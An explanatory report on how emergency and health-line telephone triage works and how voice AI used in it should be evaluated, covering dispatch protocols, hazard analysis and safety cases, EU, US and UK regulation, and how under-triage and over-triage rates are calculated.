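# What evaluating voice AI in emergency and clinical triage calls should require

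## How telephone triage works and where voice AI is used in it

Telephone triage means assessing a medical problem over the phone to decide how urgent it is and what response it should get. Emergency lines such as 911 in the United States, 999 in Britain and 112 across the European Union use it to decide whether to send an ambulance, and how fast. Health lines such as England's NHS 111 use it to direct people who feel ill to an emergency department, a family doctor or rest at home. The call-taker, also known in some services as a dispatcher, telecommunicator or call handler, answers the call and assesses the problem. Call-takers cannot see the patient, and they are often talking to a relative or a passer-by.

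Voice AI is software that processes the speech in these calls. Some systems transcribe the call or flag dangers to the call-taker, and others talk to the caller. The harm a system can do depends on which step of the call it takes over or influences.

### An emergency call from pick-up to instructions

Suppose a woman in the United States dials 911 because her brother is having a seizure. Her call reaches a 911 centre, formally called a public safety answering point. The centre works out which service she needs, then either asks the medical questions itself or transfers her to someone who will, according to training slides from NAEMSP (2025), the US association of emergency medical services physicians.

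Many centres in the United States and Britain question callers with the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a commercial protocol that displays each question on the call-taker's screen. In the first stage, called "case entry", the call-taker takes the address and phone number and asks whether the patient is awake and breathing, according to *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, a study of ambulance calls. Once the call-taker has the address, an ambulance can set off even if the line drops. The call-taker also asks what the problem is and exactly what happened. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, which covers one English ambulance service, explains that if the patient is neither conscious nor breathing, the call-taker immediately assigns a cardiac arrest code, which brings the highest level of response. The brother in this example is breathing,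 so the call-taker continues with the questions.

The call-taker now picks the main complaint from a list. Slides from NAEMSP (2024) list 32 complaints, each with its own key questions. Seizures are covered by protocol 12. *Cross-sectional study of the prehospital management of adult patients* examined an English ambulance service where the answers to protocol 12's questions produced descriptors such as "continuous or multiple fitting" or "effective breathing not verified". These descriptors set the call's priority and target response time.

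MPDS stores the result as a code made of a number for the complaint, a letter for the severity, from A up to E, and a number for the sub-type. *Nine golden codes*, a study of helicopter dispatch in the East of England, gives 09-E-01 as an example. Complaint 9 is cardiac or respiratory arrest, E means sending several units at once with lights and sirens, and 01 means that the patient is not breathing at all. Staff can change the code by hand if they learn more during the call.

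Dispatch software matches each code to a standard set of vehicles and crews, as *9-1-1 Call Data Modeling to Assess the Influence of a Mass Gathering* describes for one American service. *Quo vadis joint emergency dispatch system?* counts 2,139 medical codes in Berlin's dispatch centre, where the least urgent ones can lead to the doctors' on-call service instead of an ambulance. A misheard answer early in the call can therefore change who responds.

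The call-taker stays on the line and gives the caller instructions until the crew arrives. Examples in the 2024 NAEMSP slides include how to do chest compressions, find a public defibrillator, help with a birth, and give naloxone for an opioid overdose. The slides describe this help as having a "zero response time". If the brother stops breathing, his sister can start treating him before the crew arrives.

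Real calls are less orderly than this. In *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*, Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2024) transcribed the openings of 38 calls to an ambulance service in South West England. Every patient was alive when the call began and went into cardiac arrest before reaching hospital. English services ask a few rapid questions before MPDS (is the patient breathing, awake, breathing noisily?) to spot the most serious cases in seconds. In half of these openings, the caller tried to explain the reason for the call while the call-taker was still asking these questions. One caller, asked whether the patient was breathing normally, began "yes well" and went on to describe a week's illness and a fall in the bathroom. The call-taker took the "yes" as an answer and moved on. The researchers had picked some of the calls because the triage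 looked doubtful, so the figure of one half should not be applied to emergency calls in general, but the pattern matters for any software that listens for a yes or a no.

### A call to a health line, and England's two steps

Suppose a father rings NHS 111 because his young daughter has a high temperature. The person who answers has no clinical training. She works through NHS Pathways, a set of algorithms that uses his answers to assign the call an outcome, called a disposition.

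Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, describe where such calls end up. The service triages more than 50,000 calls a day. Non-clinicians refer about 24% of callers directly to emergency care and 8% to a family doctor, dentist or pharmacy, and advise 15% to look after themselves. About half go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings the patient back and triages the problem again using software. The clinician chooses a level of urgency, ranging from an emergency to care within one or two hours to self-care, and a setting, such as a home visit or a routine appointment.

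The father may thus hear two different answers in one night, and the second is usually less urgent. In earlier work by the same group, clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of the calls they triaged again and raised it for about 12%.

Outside the United Kingdom, clinicians (mostly nurses) typically do the triage on health lines from the start, as on Australia's Healthdirect. The English model is especially relevant to voice AI because it already divides the work between call handlers without medical training, who follow an algorithm, and clinicians, who check many of the results. A service that wanted to replace the call handlers with software could compare its performance with theirs, but would also have to specify what role the clinicians would have.

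### Scripts and judgement

MPDS and NHS Pathways are scripted protocols. The other main design, criteria-based dispatch, is common in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in continental Europe. According to Bohm and Kurland (2018), in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, both MPDS and criteria-based systems sort every call under a main complaint, but MPDS supplies the interview questions, while criteria-based dispatch relies on the call-taker's experience to choose them.

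The dispatch centre of the Swiss canton of Vaud relies heavily on its call-takers' experience. They are nurses and paramedics with at least five years in the field, according to *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*. They must ask about consciousness and breathing and assign each call a keyword from a fixed list, but otherwise they decide what to ask. They send an ambulance with lights and sirens only if they believe the patient's life is at risk.

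Copenhagen relies somewhat more on a script. Its call-takers, also nurses and paramedics, use the Danish Index for Emergency Care. They begin by asking what is wrong and whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. If they can rule out cardiac arrest, they use a flowchart with 38 main categories to assign a priority from A (most urgent) to E, and the software then suggests a response, according to *Why and when citizens call for emergency help*. Colleagues who take no part in the medical decision send the vehicle, according to *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*. Geneva uses a hybrid system in which call-takers choose among 53 symptoms, but only 11 of these had their own protocol when *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* described it.

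*If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* reports that participating call-takers were overwhelmingly positive about using MPDS, a scripted system, for cardiac arrest calls. One said that "you follow it, word for word", and another valued that callers get the same service whoever picks up.

The design also affects what an evaluator can check. Where there is a script, an evaluator can compare the call with it and measure protocol compliance, meaning how closely the call-taker or the software followed the script. Vaud has almost no script, so an evaluator there has to judge whether the questions were good, which requires a clinician, or whether the decision turned out to be right, which requires data from the ambulance or the hospital.

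### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose a service receives 100 calls and treats 27 of them as emergencies. People who later assess the patients more closely, such as ambulance crews or hospital doctors, find that 10 of the 100 calls were emergencies. Their finding is the reference standard.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as an emergency | 9 | 18 | 27 |
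| Treated as less urgent | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| All calls | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The one emergency that got a less urgent response than it needed was under-triaged. The 18 callers who got a more urgent response than they needed were over-triaged. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the service treated as emergencies (9 out of 10, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it treated as non-emergencies (72 out of 90, or 80%). Positive predictive value is the share of calls treated as emergencies that were emergencies (9 out of 27, or one third).

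The service's positive predictive value is only one third, despite its 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, because few callers in this example have emergencies. If 50 of the 100 callers had emergencies, a service with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 45 of them along with 10 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would be 82%. A predictive value measured on an emergency line is therefore a poor guide to how the same software would perform on a line where almost no callers are in danger.

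Dispatch systems lean towards over-triage by design, to avoid missing patients in critical need. Bohm and Kurland point out that this ties up ambulances and raises the risk of injury to their crews. They found no consensus on how much over-triage or under-triage is acceptable, and they rated the evidence on accuracy in the 18 studies they reviewed as low or very low overall.

Sexton and colleagues followed 98,946 calls in England that non-clinicians and then clinicians had triaged. The non-clinicians judged that 70,428 of these patients needed care within two hours, and about 21% of those patients went to an emergency department in the following day. The clinicians put only 19,984 patients in that group, and 46% of them went. The clinicians therefore raised far fewer false alarms, but they also missed more patients who went to an emergency department. Using a threshold of care within six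 hours, the non-clinicians identified 93.5% of those patients and the clinicians identified 80.4%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because the sample leaves out everyone whom the non-clinicians sent directly to emergency care, who were presumably the clearest cases. The percentages also reflect whether patients went to hospital, which is not the same as whether they needed to. Patients heard the clinician's advice last, and people who are told to go to hospital are more likely to go, which inflates the clinician's score.

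### Inside a voice system

Many voice systems are a chain of separate programs. Speech recognition turns the call audio into text, which goes to a classifier or a language model. A classifier is trained on past calls to produce a label or a score, such as the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more arrests (higher sensitivity) but sets off more false alarms (lower specificity). A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can classify calls too, and it can also compose the next thing to say and trigger actions such as transferring the call or sending a text message. If the system talks to the caller, rather than only scoring recordings or prompting a call-taker, a final program turns the reply into synthetic speech.

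A mistake early in the chain affects the steps that follow. If the sister in the first example says "he's fitting" and the speech recognition writes "he's sitting", the language model receives no mention of a seizure. The text also leaves out much of what a human call-taker would notice, such as sobbing, slurred words or a gasping breath in the background. Detecting when the caller has finished speaking is another weak point, because a two-second silence may mean that she has finished her answer or that she is checking whether her brother's chest is moving.

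A newer design replaces the chain with a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. It can use tone and background noise and reply faster, but it is harder to inspect. In a chain, the transcript is the text the language model worked from, so an evaluator can find the step that failed. A call handled by a single audio model can still be transcribed, but the transcript is a record of the call, not of what the model used.

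### The roles in use in 2026

Services use this software for five main jobs: auditing finished calls, prompting a call-taker during a call, answering a non-emergency line, screening emergency calls when no human is free, and triaging patients on its own. Most of the deployments that made the news in 2026 were on non-emergency lines in the United States. Screening of 911 calls was rare. The news is a poor guide to how common the other three jobs are, because local outlets are more likely to cover a talking assistant with a name than software that scores recordings.

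The broadest adoption figure comes from Carey (2026), in *Survey*, which reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure combines centres that were only evaluating AI with those whose software talks to the public, so actual use must be lower. The survey also questioned 740 people who work in emergency communications rather than counting centres. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

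**Non-emergency lines.** People call these lines to report a noisy party or ask for a copy of a police report, for example, and in many places the staff who answer them also answer 911. One product, Aurelian's AVA, appears repeatedly in news reports. In Lake County, Indiana, it had handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to an October report from CBS News, *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). The sheriff's office in Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, had adopted it by the end of September, according to Fox 96.9's *Wisconsin sheriff's office deploys AI program to help manage call load* (2026). Brown County, Wisconsin, followed in October. WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) gives more detail than most such reports. It says the county received about 160,000 non-emergency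 calls in 2025, that AVA costs $110,000 a year, with a state grant covering 90%, and that three other Wisconsin communities already used the product. It mentions several months of testing but gives no results.

Other dispatch centres and police departments have adopted or announced AI assistants for non-emergency calls. Calhoun County's dispatch centre introduced "Callie", which works in 45 languages, in June (WKFR, *Calhoun County Dispatch Welcomes Callie, An AI Assistant For Nonemergency Calls*, 2026). In August, a regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts announced a phased start (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). Boulder's police chose "Ashley", which runs on technology from the police supplier Axon (Ankeney, *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). Police in Winter Garden, Florida, introduced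 AI in November to cut waiting times (Cleavenger, *Winter Garden police introduce AI technology to handle nonemergency calls*, 2026). The usual motive is a staff shortage, which Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes as common among emergency call centres.

Some triage still happens on non-emergency lines, because people ring the wrong number or do not realise how ill someone is. In Brown County the software must transfer any caller who may need an emergency response, and callers can also ask for a person. The Salt Lake Valley centre, which planned to launch its own agent on 4 December 2026, has a similar rule. In KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*, its director said the agent is "set very sensitive" to emergencies. The centre should support that claim with the percentage of real emergencies the agent recognises.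 It receives about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year. If one in a thousand of them were a real emergency (an invented figure, for illustration) and the software recognised 95% of those, it would still miss 30 a year.

**Screening emergency calls.** New Orleans uses AI to screen some 911 calls made near car crashes. A crash on a busy road can bring dozens of calls, which can delay a caller with a different emergency. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) explains that the AI takes a call only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. Carbyne's software establishes whether the caller is ringing about the same crash. If so, it can give an update; if not, the call goes to a human. The city's 911 agency said in August 2026 that it had worked this way for about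 two years. The dangerous error is mistaking a new emergency, such as a pedestrian collapsing near the crash, for a duplicate report.

Some voice AI listens to a call and prompts the human call-taker with a question or a warning about a condition. The call-taker still talks to the caller and makes the decision. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026). A randomised trial in Copenhagen tested alerts for cardiac arrest.

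Auditing software scores a recording or transcript after the call ends, for example on whether the call-taker asked about breathing and how they worded the question. Ambulance dispatch doesn't depend on the score, but a wrong score can distort a call-taker's appraisal or the service's understanding of its own mistakes.

**Triaging alone.** In this role the software decides whether a patient needs an ambulance, a clinic or rest, and the caller acts on the answer before any human has reviewed it. On NHS 111 the software would replace the non-clinician who handles the call, and its decision would be final for the half of calls that no clinician triages again. None of the American deployments described above has this role. Their operators all say that emergencies go to a person, but the software already decides alone which calls are not emergencies.

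## Defining the system's role and the ways it could harm callers

An evaluation should begin with a written statement of what the system is for. Suppose a caller tells a voice agent that a man has chest discomfort, and the agent gives the caller the phone number of the man's doctor. An agent on a nurse line may have made a poor triage decision, while one on a county's non-emergency line should not have made a triage decision at all. Nobody can classify or count such mistakes until the service has written down the agent's job.

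### Writing the statement

The statement should cover who calls, what the system may decide, which dispositions it can give, and when it must hand over to a person. For the agent on the county line, it might read:

- Callers are adults and children, ringing for themselves or for someone else, in English or Spanish. Some of them will have an emergency.
- The agent decides whether a call is one of twelve routine requests, such as a noise complaint or a request for a police report. It does not judge how ill anyone is.
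- It can log a routine request, transfer the call to the non-emergency desk or transfer it to 911.
- It transfers to 911 as soon as a caller mentions a symptom, an injury, a fire, a weapon or any other danger. It transfers to the desk if the caller asks for a person or if it fails twice to understand an answer. If nobody at the desk picks up within 30 seconds, the call joins the 911 queue.

Each line gives the evaluator something to test. If children call, the test calls need children's voices. If the agent has only three dispositions, a call that ends in any other way is an error, even if the caller comes to no harm. A looser statement, such as "assists with non-emergency calls", would let almost any behaviour pass. Precision matters most for systems built on a language model, which can generate any sentence, including medical advice that nobody authorised.

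### Emergencies on a non-emergency line

Non-emergency lines still receive some emergencies, which is why Brown County and the Salt Lake Valley centre have told their agents to transfer them. A service can estimate how many it receives before it installs anything. Its records should show how many calls staff already transfer to 911. That count leaves out the emergencies staff missed, so clinicians should also listen to a random sample of recordings. The sample has to be large, because if they find no emergencies in 1,000 calls, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 (the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of calls). On a line with 160,000 calls a year, like Brown County's, that would be about 480 emergencies a year.

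A recorded greeting that tells callers to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency helps only those who know they are having one. The system's stated role and its testing therefore both have to cover misdirected calls.

### One call, step by step

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could lead to harm, their consequences, and the safeguards against them. Suppose a 74-year-old man is having a heart attack, but his wife thinks the "funny feeling" he has had in his chest since lunch is indigestion. She doesn't want to trouble 911, so she calls the county's non-emergency line and asks if someone could look in on him.

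| Step | Failure | Consequence | How it would show | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | The agent crashes or the line drops | She gives up, and nobody knows she called | Phone logs of outages and abandoned calls | Calls switch to staff if the agent fails; staff ring back dropped callers |
| Recognition | The transcript loses the word "chest" | The language model receives no symptom | Someone compares the recording with the transcript | The agent asks again when a word is unclear, then transfers |
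| Question | The agent takes her address but never asks if anyone is ill | She doesn't mention that he is grey and sweating | Reviewers check calls for the question | The agent asks every caller if anyone is ill, hurt or in danger |
| Interpretation | The agent accepts "it's probably indigestion" as the answer | It treats the call as routine | Clinicians review a sample of routine calls | Any symptom triggers a transfer, whatever the caller thinks caused it |
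| Disposition | The agent logs a visit by a police officer, or suggests an antacid | Help comes hours late or not at all | Staff match logged calls with later ambulance calls to the same address | The software blocks advice and limits which calls the agent can log |
| Hand-over | The transfer rings unanswered, or she has to start again and plays the problem down | She hangs up, or the 911 call-taker hears only about indigestion | Logs of failed transfers and waiting times | The agent stays on the line until a person answers, and passes on her own words |
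| Follow-up | The agent ends the call without saying what to do if he gets worse | She waits for the officer while he deteriorates | Repeat calls from the same number | Every call ends with advice on when to dial 911; staff check logged requests within minutes |

Phone logs show dropped calls, but they may not show errors of recognition or interpretation, because the conversation seems to go well and the system records a completed request. The service will find these errors only if it listens to calls that seemed routine or checks what happened to the patients.

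Several of these safeguards could fail together. The rule that any symptom triggers a transfer depends on the transcript, so it doesn't work if the software has lost the word "chest". Asking again when a word is unclear doesn't help if the software assigns high confidence to the wrong word. The fixed question about illness is more useful because it prompts the woman to describe the problem a second time, probably in different words. The evaluator should check whether the failure each safeguard is meant to catch would also disable it.

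Safeguards can also harm callers. If the agent transfers everyone who mentions a symptom to 911, it will transfer a man who calls to complain about a party and says the noise has given him a headache. Enough of these calls would make other people wait longer. The service should estimate the number of extra transfers and check that the 911 desk can take them at its busiest hour.

The team doing the analysis should include call-takers and a clinician as well as engineers. Teams usually score each hazard for severity and likelihood, once without the safeguard and once with it. Before testing, the likelihoods are mostly guesses, and the team should label them as such.

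### The safety case

After a hazard analysis has shown what could go wrong, a clinical safety case sets out why the service believes the system is safe enough to use despite those hazards. The safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, and evidence for each step of the argument.

The county might claim that its agent passes callers with a medical problem to 911 at least as reliably as its staff do now. The argument could be that the agent asks every caller if anyone is ill, recognises the answer, transfers the call if the answer is yes or unclear, and stays on the line until someone picks up. Each step needs its own evidence, such as recordings of test calls, a comparison with current staff and a log of transfer times. Listing the steps makes gaps in the evidence easy to see. For example, a vendor's 98% accuracy figure would not support the claim if the test calls were all noise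 complaints.

The health service in England requires safety cases under two standards, DCB0129 for the makers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that use them. NHS England explains both in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The standards date from 2009 and are mandatory, with a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A maker must keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, normally a registered clinician trained in risk management.

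Clinical risk management relies mainly on three documents. The clinical risk management plan sets out how the organisation will find and judge hazards, and which risks it will accept. The hazard log records each hazard, its safeguards and its current status, much like the table above. The clinical safety case report presents the safety argument and evidence at a particular point, such as a new release. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes one of its approval processes, in which the Clinical Safety Group reviews all three documents before authorising a product for release.

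Dividing safety work between maker and user suits voice AI well. The maker knows how often its speech recognition fails on poor lines, but only the service knows that two people staff the desk at night or that many local callers speak Punjabi. A service that simply files the maker's safety case has not assessed these local hazards.

The standards prescribe a process but set no maximum miss rate, so a service could complete every document and still accept a poor system. The current versions date from 2018, before services had voice agents built on large language models. NHS England is revising them, and its public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

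### How the role determines legal duties

The statement of role also matters legally, because regulators classify software largely by its intended purpose. In both the European Union and the United States, they also consider the maker's advertising when determining that purpose, so a disclaimer alone cannot settle it. If a maker advertises that its agent "detects medical emergencies", a line in the manual saying the product is not for medical use may do little to change how regulators classify it.

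### European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Point 5(d) of Annex III puts three kinds of AI in this category: those that evaluate or classify emergency calls, those that dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and those that triage emergency patients.

The Act does not define an emergency call. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest borrowing the definition from EU telecoms law, which refers to people contacting a public safety answering point to get emergency help. An answering point is the place that first receives such calls, under the responsibility of a public authority or a private organisation that the country recognises.

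The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of high-risk software, including software that sorts 112 calls by urgency, points out which waiting call to answer first, or only listens and helps a human call-taker to spot a life-threatening problem. Software that transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate the call.

A small change to a product can move it across this boundary. Highlighting the word "chest" in a transcript would probably fall outside the category, while showing "possible heart attack" next to it would fall inside. A transcript that misses the word "chest" can mislead a call-taker in either case, so the lighter classification doesn't show that a product is safe. The Commission published these guidelines as a draft, so the boundary may also change.

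The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates in July 2026. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including those in point 5(d). They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. Many medical devices are in this second group. Some triage software will fall into both groups. Its maker follows the assessment procedure for medical devices and would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

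Systems already on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public dispatch centre could install a call classifier in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Replacing the language model in the product might well count as a significant change, so the centre should ask the maker how it will handle updates.

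Once the duties apply, the maker must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. For a call classifier that is not a medical device, the maker assesses its own compliance. Biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside body's assessment under the Act, so a buyer can't assume that a classifier has been independently tested because it complies with the Act.

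### United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to point 5(d). The main question there is whether the software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions under which software that supports clinical decisions is exempt. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, such as symptoms or test results. It must make recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient or caregiver. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

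An agent that tells the woman what to do about her husband's chest fails the third condition, because she is a caregiver, not a health care professional. Software that shows "possible heart attack" to a 911 call-taker may fail it too. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care, and many call-takers may not qualify. The FDA also does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. It lists an alert for a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, as an example of a device.

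The design of the software matters too. The FDA gives software that analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis as an example of a device. By the same reasoning, a model that analyses the sound of a patient's breathing for signs of cardiac arrest would probably fail the first condition, even if a similar product that uses only the transcript would pass.

In 2022, the FDA's list of low-risk software on which it would not enforce its device rules included questionnaires that ask about symptoms and recommend a type of health care facility. A maker would have a weak case for including a triage agent that decides whether a man with chest discomfort needs an ambulance, because the FDA's policy on device software lists patient-specific diagnosis and treatment recommendations to non-professionals among the functions it regulates. A service should ask the maker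 for the FDA's view in writing.

The evidence a maker must provide depends on the device's class. Most class II devices need a premarket notification, in which the maker usually shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Neither process would establish whether the agent works with a county's own callers and staff.

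### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces these regulations. An agent that assesses the husband's symptoms and chooses a disposition would probably be a medical device, while one that only takes his name and address and passes on the call would probably not. The device's class determines whether the maker can declare compliance itself or needs an approved body to check it. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

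Complying with the device rules does not replace the safety case. Makers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management, but NHS England also requires them to complete DCB0129 wherever it applies.

### Police and city lines

A non-medical line can fall outside nearly all of these rules. In the EU, a city's information line is not a public safety answering point, and none of the Commission's examples for point 5(d) is a non-emergency line. But an agent that decides which callers to send to 112 is sorting emergencies from other calls, so there is an argument that point 5(d) covers it. A city should get legal advice before it relies on either reading. Under both readings, the agent generally has to make clear to callers that they are talking to AI. The July 2026 postponement does not cover that duty, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains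 in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

In the United States, the FDA does not treat general office and communication software as a medical device, so an agent that logs noise complaints does not need FDA clearance. In England, DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply to health and social care, so they do not cover an agent on 101, the police non-emergency number, unless it also has a health role.

These boundaries can give makers a bad incentive. An agent that asks the woman if her husband is short of breath, and uses her answer to judge the urgency, starts to look like a medical device. A maker could avoid this by removing every question about health, but that would make the product more dangerous. It would be better for the agent to ask every caller if anyone is ill or hurt, and to transfer the call if the answer is yes or unclear. The agent then leaves the judgement of how ill the man is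 to someone who can make it.

Where no regulator asks for evidence, the city or police force can require it in the contract. The maker should supply a statement of the system's role, a hazard log and a safety case that covers misdirected emergencies before launch, and update all three whenever it changes the software.

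## Measuring under-triage and over-triage

A safety case for a voice system usually includes a claim about how many emergencies the system misses. The usual measure is the under-triage rate, but researchers calculate it in two common ways, and one can give a figure three times as high as the other for the same calls.

### A year of ambulance missions in Vaud

*Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* covers 27,886 ambulance missions in Vaud in 2011. After each mission, the crew scored the patient's condition from 0 to 7 on the NACA scale, which is common in western Europe. The researchers counted a score of 4 or more as severe, where 4 means that the patient's vital signs could deteriorate and 7 means a lethal injury or illness. They decided in advance that every severe case should get an ambulance with lights and sirens.

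| | Severe | Not severe | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and sirens | 3,416 | 12,333 | 15,749 |
| No lights and sirens | 561 | 11,576 | 12,137 |
| All missions | 3,977 | 23,909 | 27,886 |

The call-takers under-triaged 561 patients. The study reports under-triage of 4.6%, which is 561 divided by the 12,137 missions without lights and sirens. This is the false omission rate, the share of calls given a low-urgency response that were emergencies. Dividing 561 by the 3,977 severe cases gives 14.1%. This is the miss rate (one minus sensitivity), the share of emergencies that the service did not treat as emergencies.

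A caller who has just been told that the ambulance will come without sirens would want to know the false omission rate, while someone about to call with an emergency would be more interested in the miss rate.

The false omission rate is a poor measure of safety on its own. If Vaud had sent no ambulances with lights and sirens all year, all 3,977 severe cases would have been among 27,886 low-urgency missions. The centre would have missed every emergency, but under-triage would have been only 14.3% by the study's formula. The rate is even more misleading on a line with few emergencies. If one call in a thousand were an emergency, an agent that never transferred anybody would miss them all, yet its maker could truthfully report a false omission rate of 0.1%.

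Over-triage has the same ambiguity. The 12,333 non-severe patients who got lights and sirens made up 78% of the urgent missions (one minus the positive predictive value) but 52% of the non-severe cases (one minus specificity). Researchers often use the share of urgent responses because it doesn't require counting the people who rightly got a lesser response. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, a study of a Norwegian hospital, explains that this group is large and hard to define.

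### How the denominator changes the conclusion

*A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) followed five Swedish hospitals that changed their rules for calling out a full trauma team, the specialists who meet a badly injured patient. Under-triage, measured as the share of severely injured patients who did not get the full team, fell slightly, from 53.8% under the old rules to 49.4% under the new ones. But the false omission rate, the share of patients without a full team who were severely injured, rose from 4.8% (50 of 1,037) to 7.1% (39 of 551). Neither change was statistically significant. The false omission rate rose because the new rules almost halved the number of smaller team call-outs, nearly all of them for people without severe injuries, which shrank the denominator.

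If a voice agent handles thousands of extra noise complaints, its false omission rate will fall even if it misses the same number of emergencies.

Comparisons between conditions can also be misleading. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) compared dispatch priorities with paramedics' findings for 96,099 dispatches in the region around Quebec City. It listed allergic reactions among the complaints with the most under-triage, because 19 of the 107 patients given a low priority (18%) turned out to be unstable or potentially unstable. But 403 patients with allergic reactions were in that state, so the miss rate was only 5%. For abdominal pain, the published under-triage rate was 7%, while the miss rate was 36% (123 of 343). A service that relied on the published rates would try to fix the wrong protocol. The paper's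 methods table gives the formula for the miss rate, but its results match the false omission rate, so readers need the counts to tell which rate was reported.

Over-triage rates are even harder to compare between countries, because studies can calculate them differently. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* (Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues, 2025) reports over-triage of 89% for injured patients in and around Oslo. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) reports 71% for ambulance calls around Tampere in Finland. The Norwegian figure is a share of patients with minor injuries, while the Finnish one is a share of urgent dispatches. Tampere's rate would be about 30% with the Norwegian formula, and Oslo's would be 62% with the Finnish one, which is lower than Tampere's 71%.

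A few studies divide the number of under-triaged people by everyone assessed, which makes the rate even smaller. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch app that under-triaged 11% of all 126 users checked. Its sensitivity was 84%, so it missed 16% of the people whom nurses would have told to call a doctor.

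An evaluation should therefore publish all four counts, as in the Vaud table, and use the miss rate as its main measure of under-triage. It should also report over-triage at the same settings, because a system that treats every call as an emergency has a miss rate of zero.

### Deciding which calls were emergencies

Every one of these rates depends on the reference standard, and evaluators mostly choose among five.

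| Reference standard | Advantage | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's severity score | A trained person sees the patient soon after the call | The patient may have changed since the call; crews score differently and know the dispatch priority |
| Hospital's urgency level | Staff can examine the patient and measure vital signs | Ambulance treatment may already have worked; covers only people who reach hospital |
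| Hospital admission | Easy to find in records | Depends on beds, age and help at home; some emergencies end in discharge the same day |
| Final diagnosis | Most reliable about the illness itself | A serious illness may not be urgent, and the call may have contained no sign of it |
| Expert review of the recording | Judges the decision on what the caller said; can include callers whom nobody saw | Experts disagree, and cannot hear answers to questions that nobody asked |

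The Vaud researchers preferred the crew's NACA score to a hospital assessment because it was made sooner after the call, when treatment had had less chance to change the patient's condition. But the score records the patient's worst state at any point in the mission, so someone who collapses in the ambulance counts as under-triaged even if nothing in the call suggested danger.

A reference standard can also depend on the decision it is meant to check. Crews around Tampere did not routinely use a severity score, so Salminen and colleagues combined the paramedic's assessment with the treatment and the transport priority. Where the paramedic's assessment did not settle the matter, they classified a death as urgent or non-urgent according to the urgency of the dispatch. The rule for non-urgent dispatches was presumably meant for people who had died before anyone called, but it would also count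 a call-taker's decision as correct when they had misjudged a dying patient. A voice system creates a similar problem if the crew sees its urgency label before scoring the patient.

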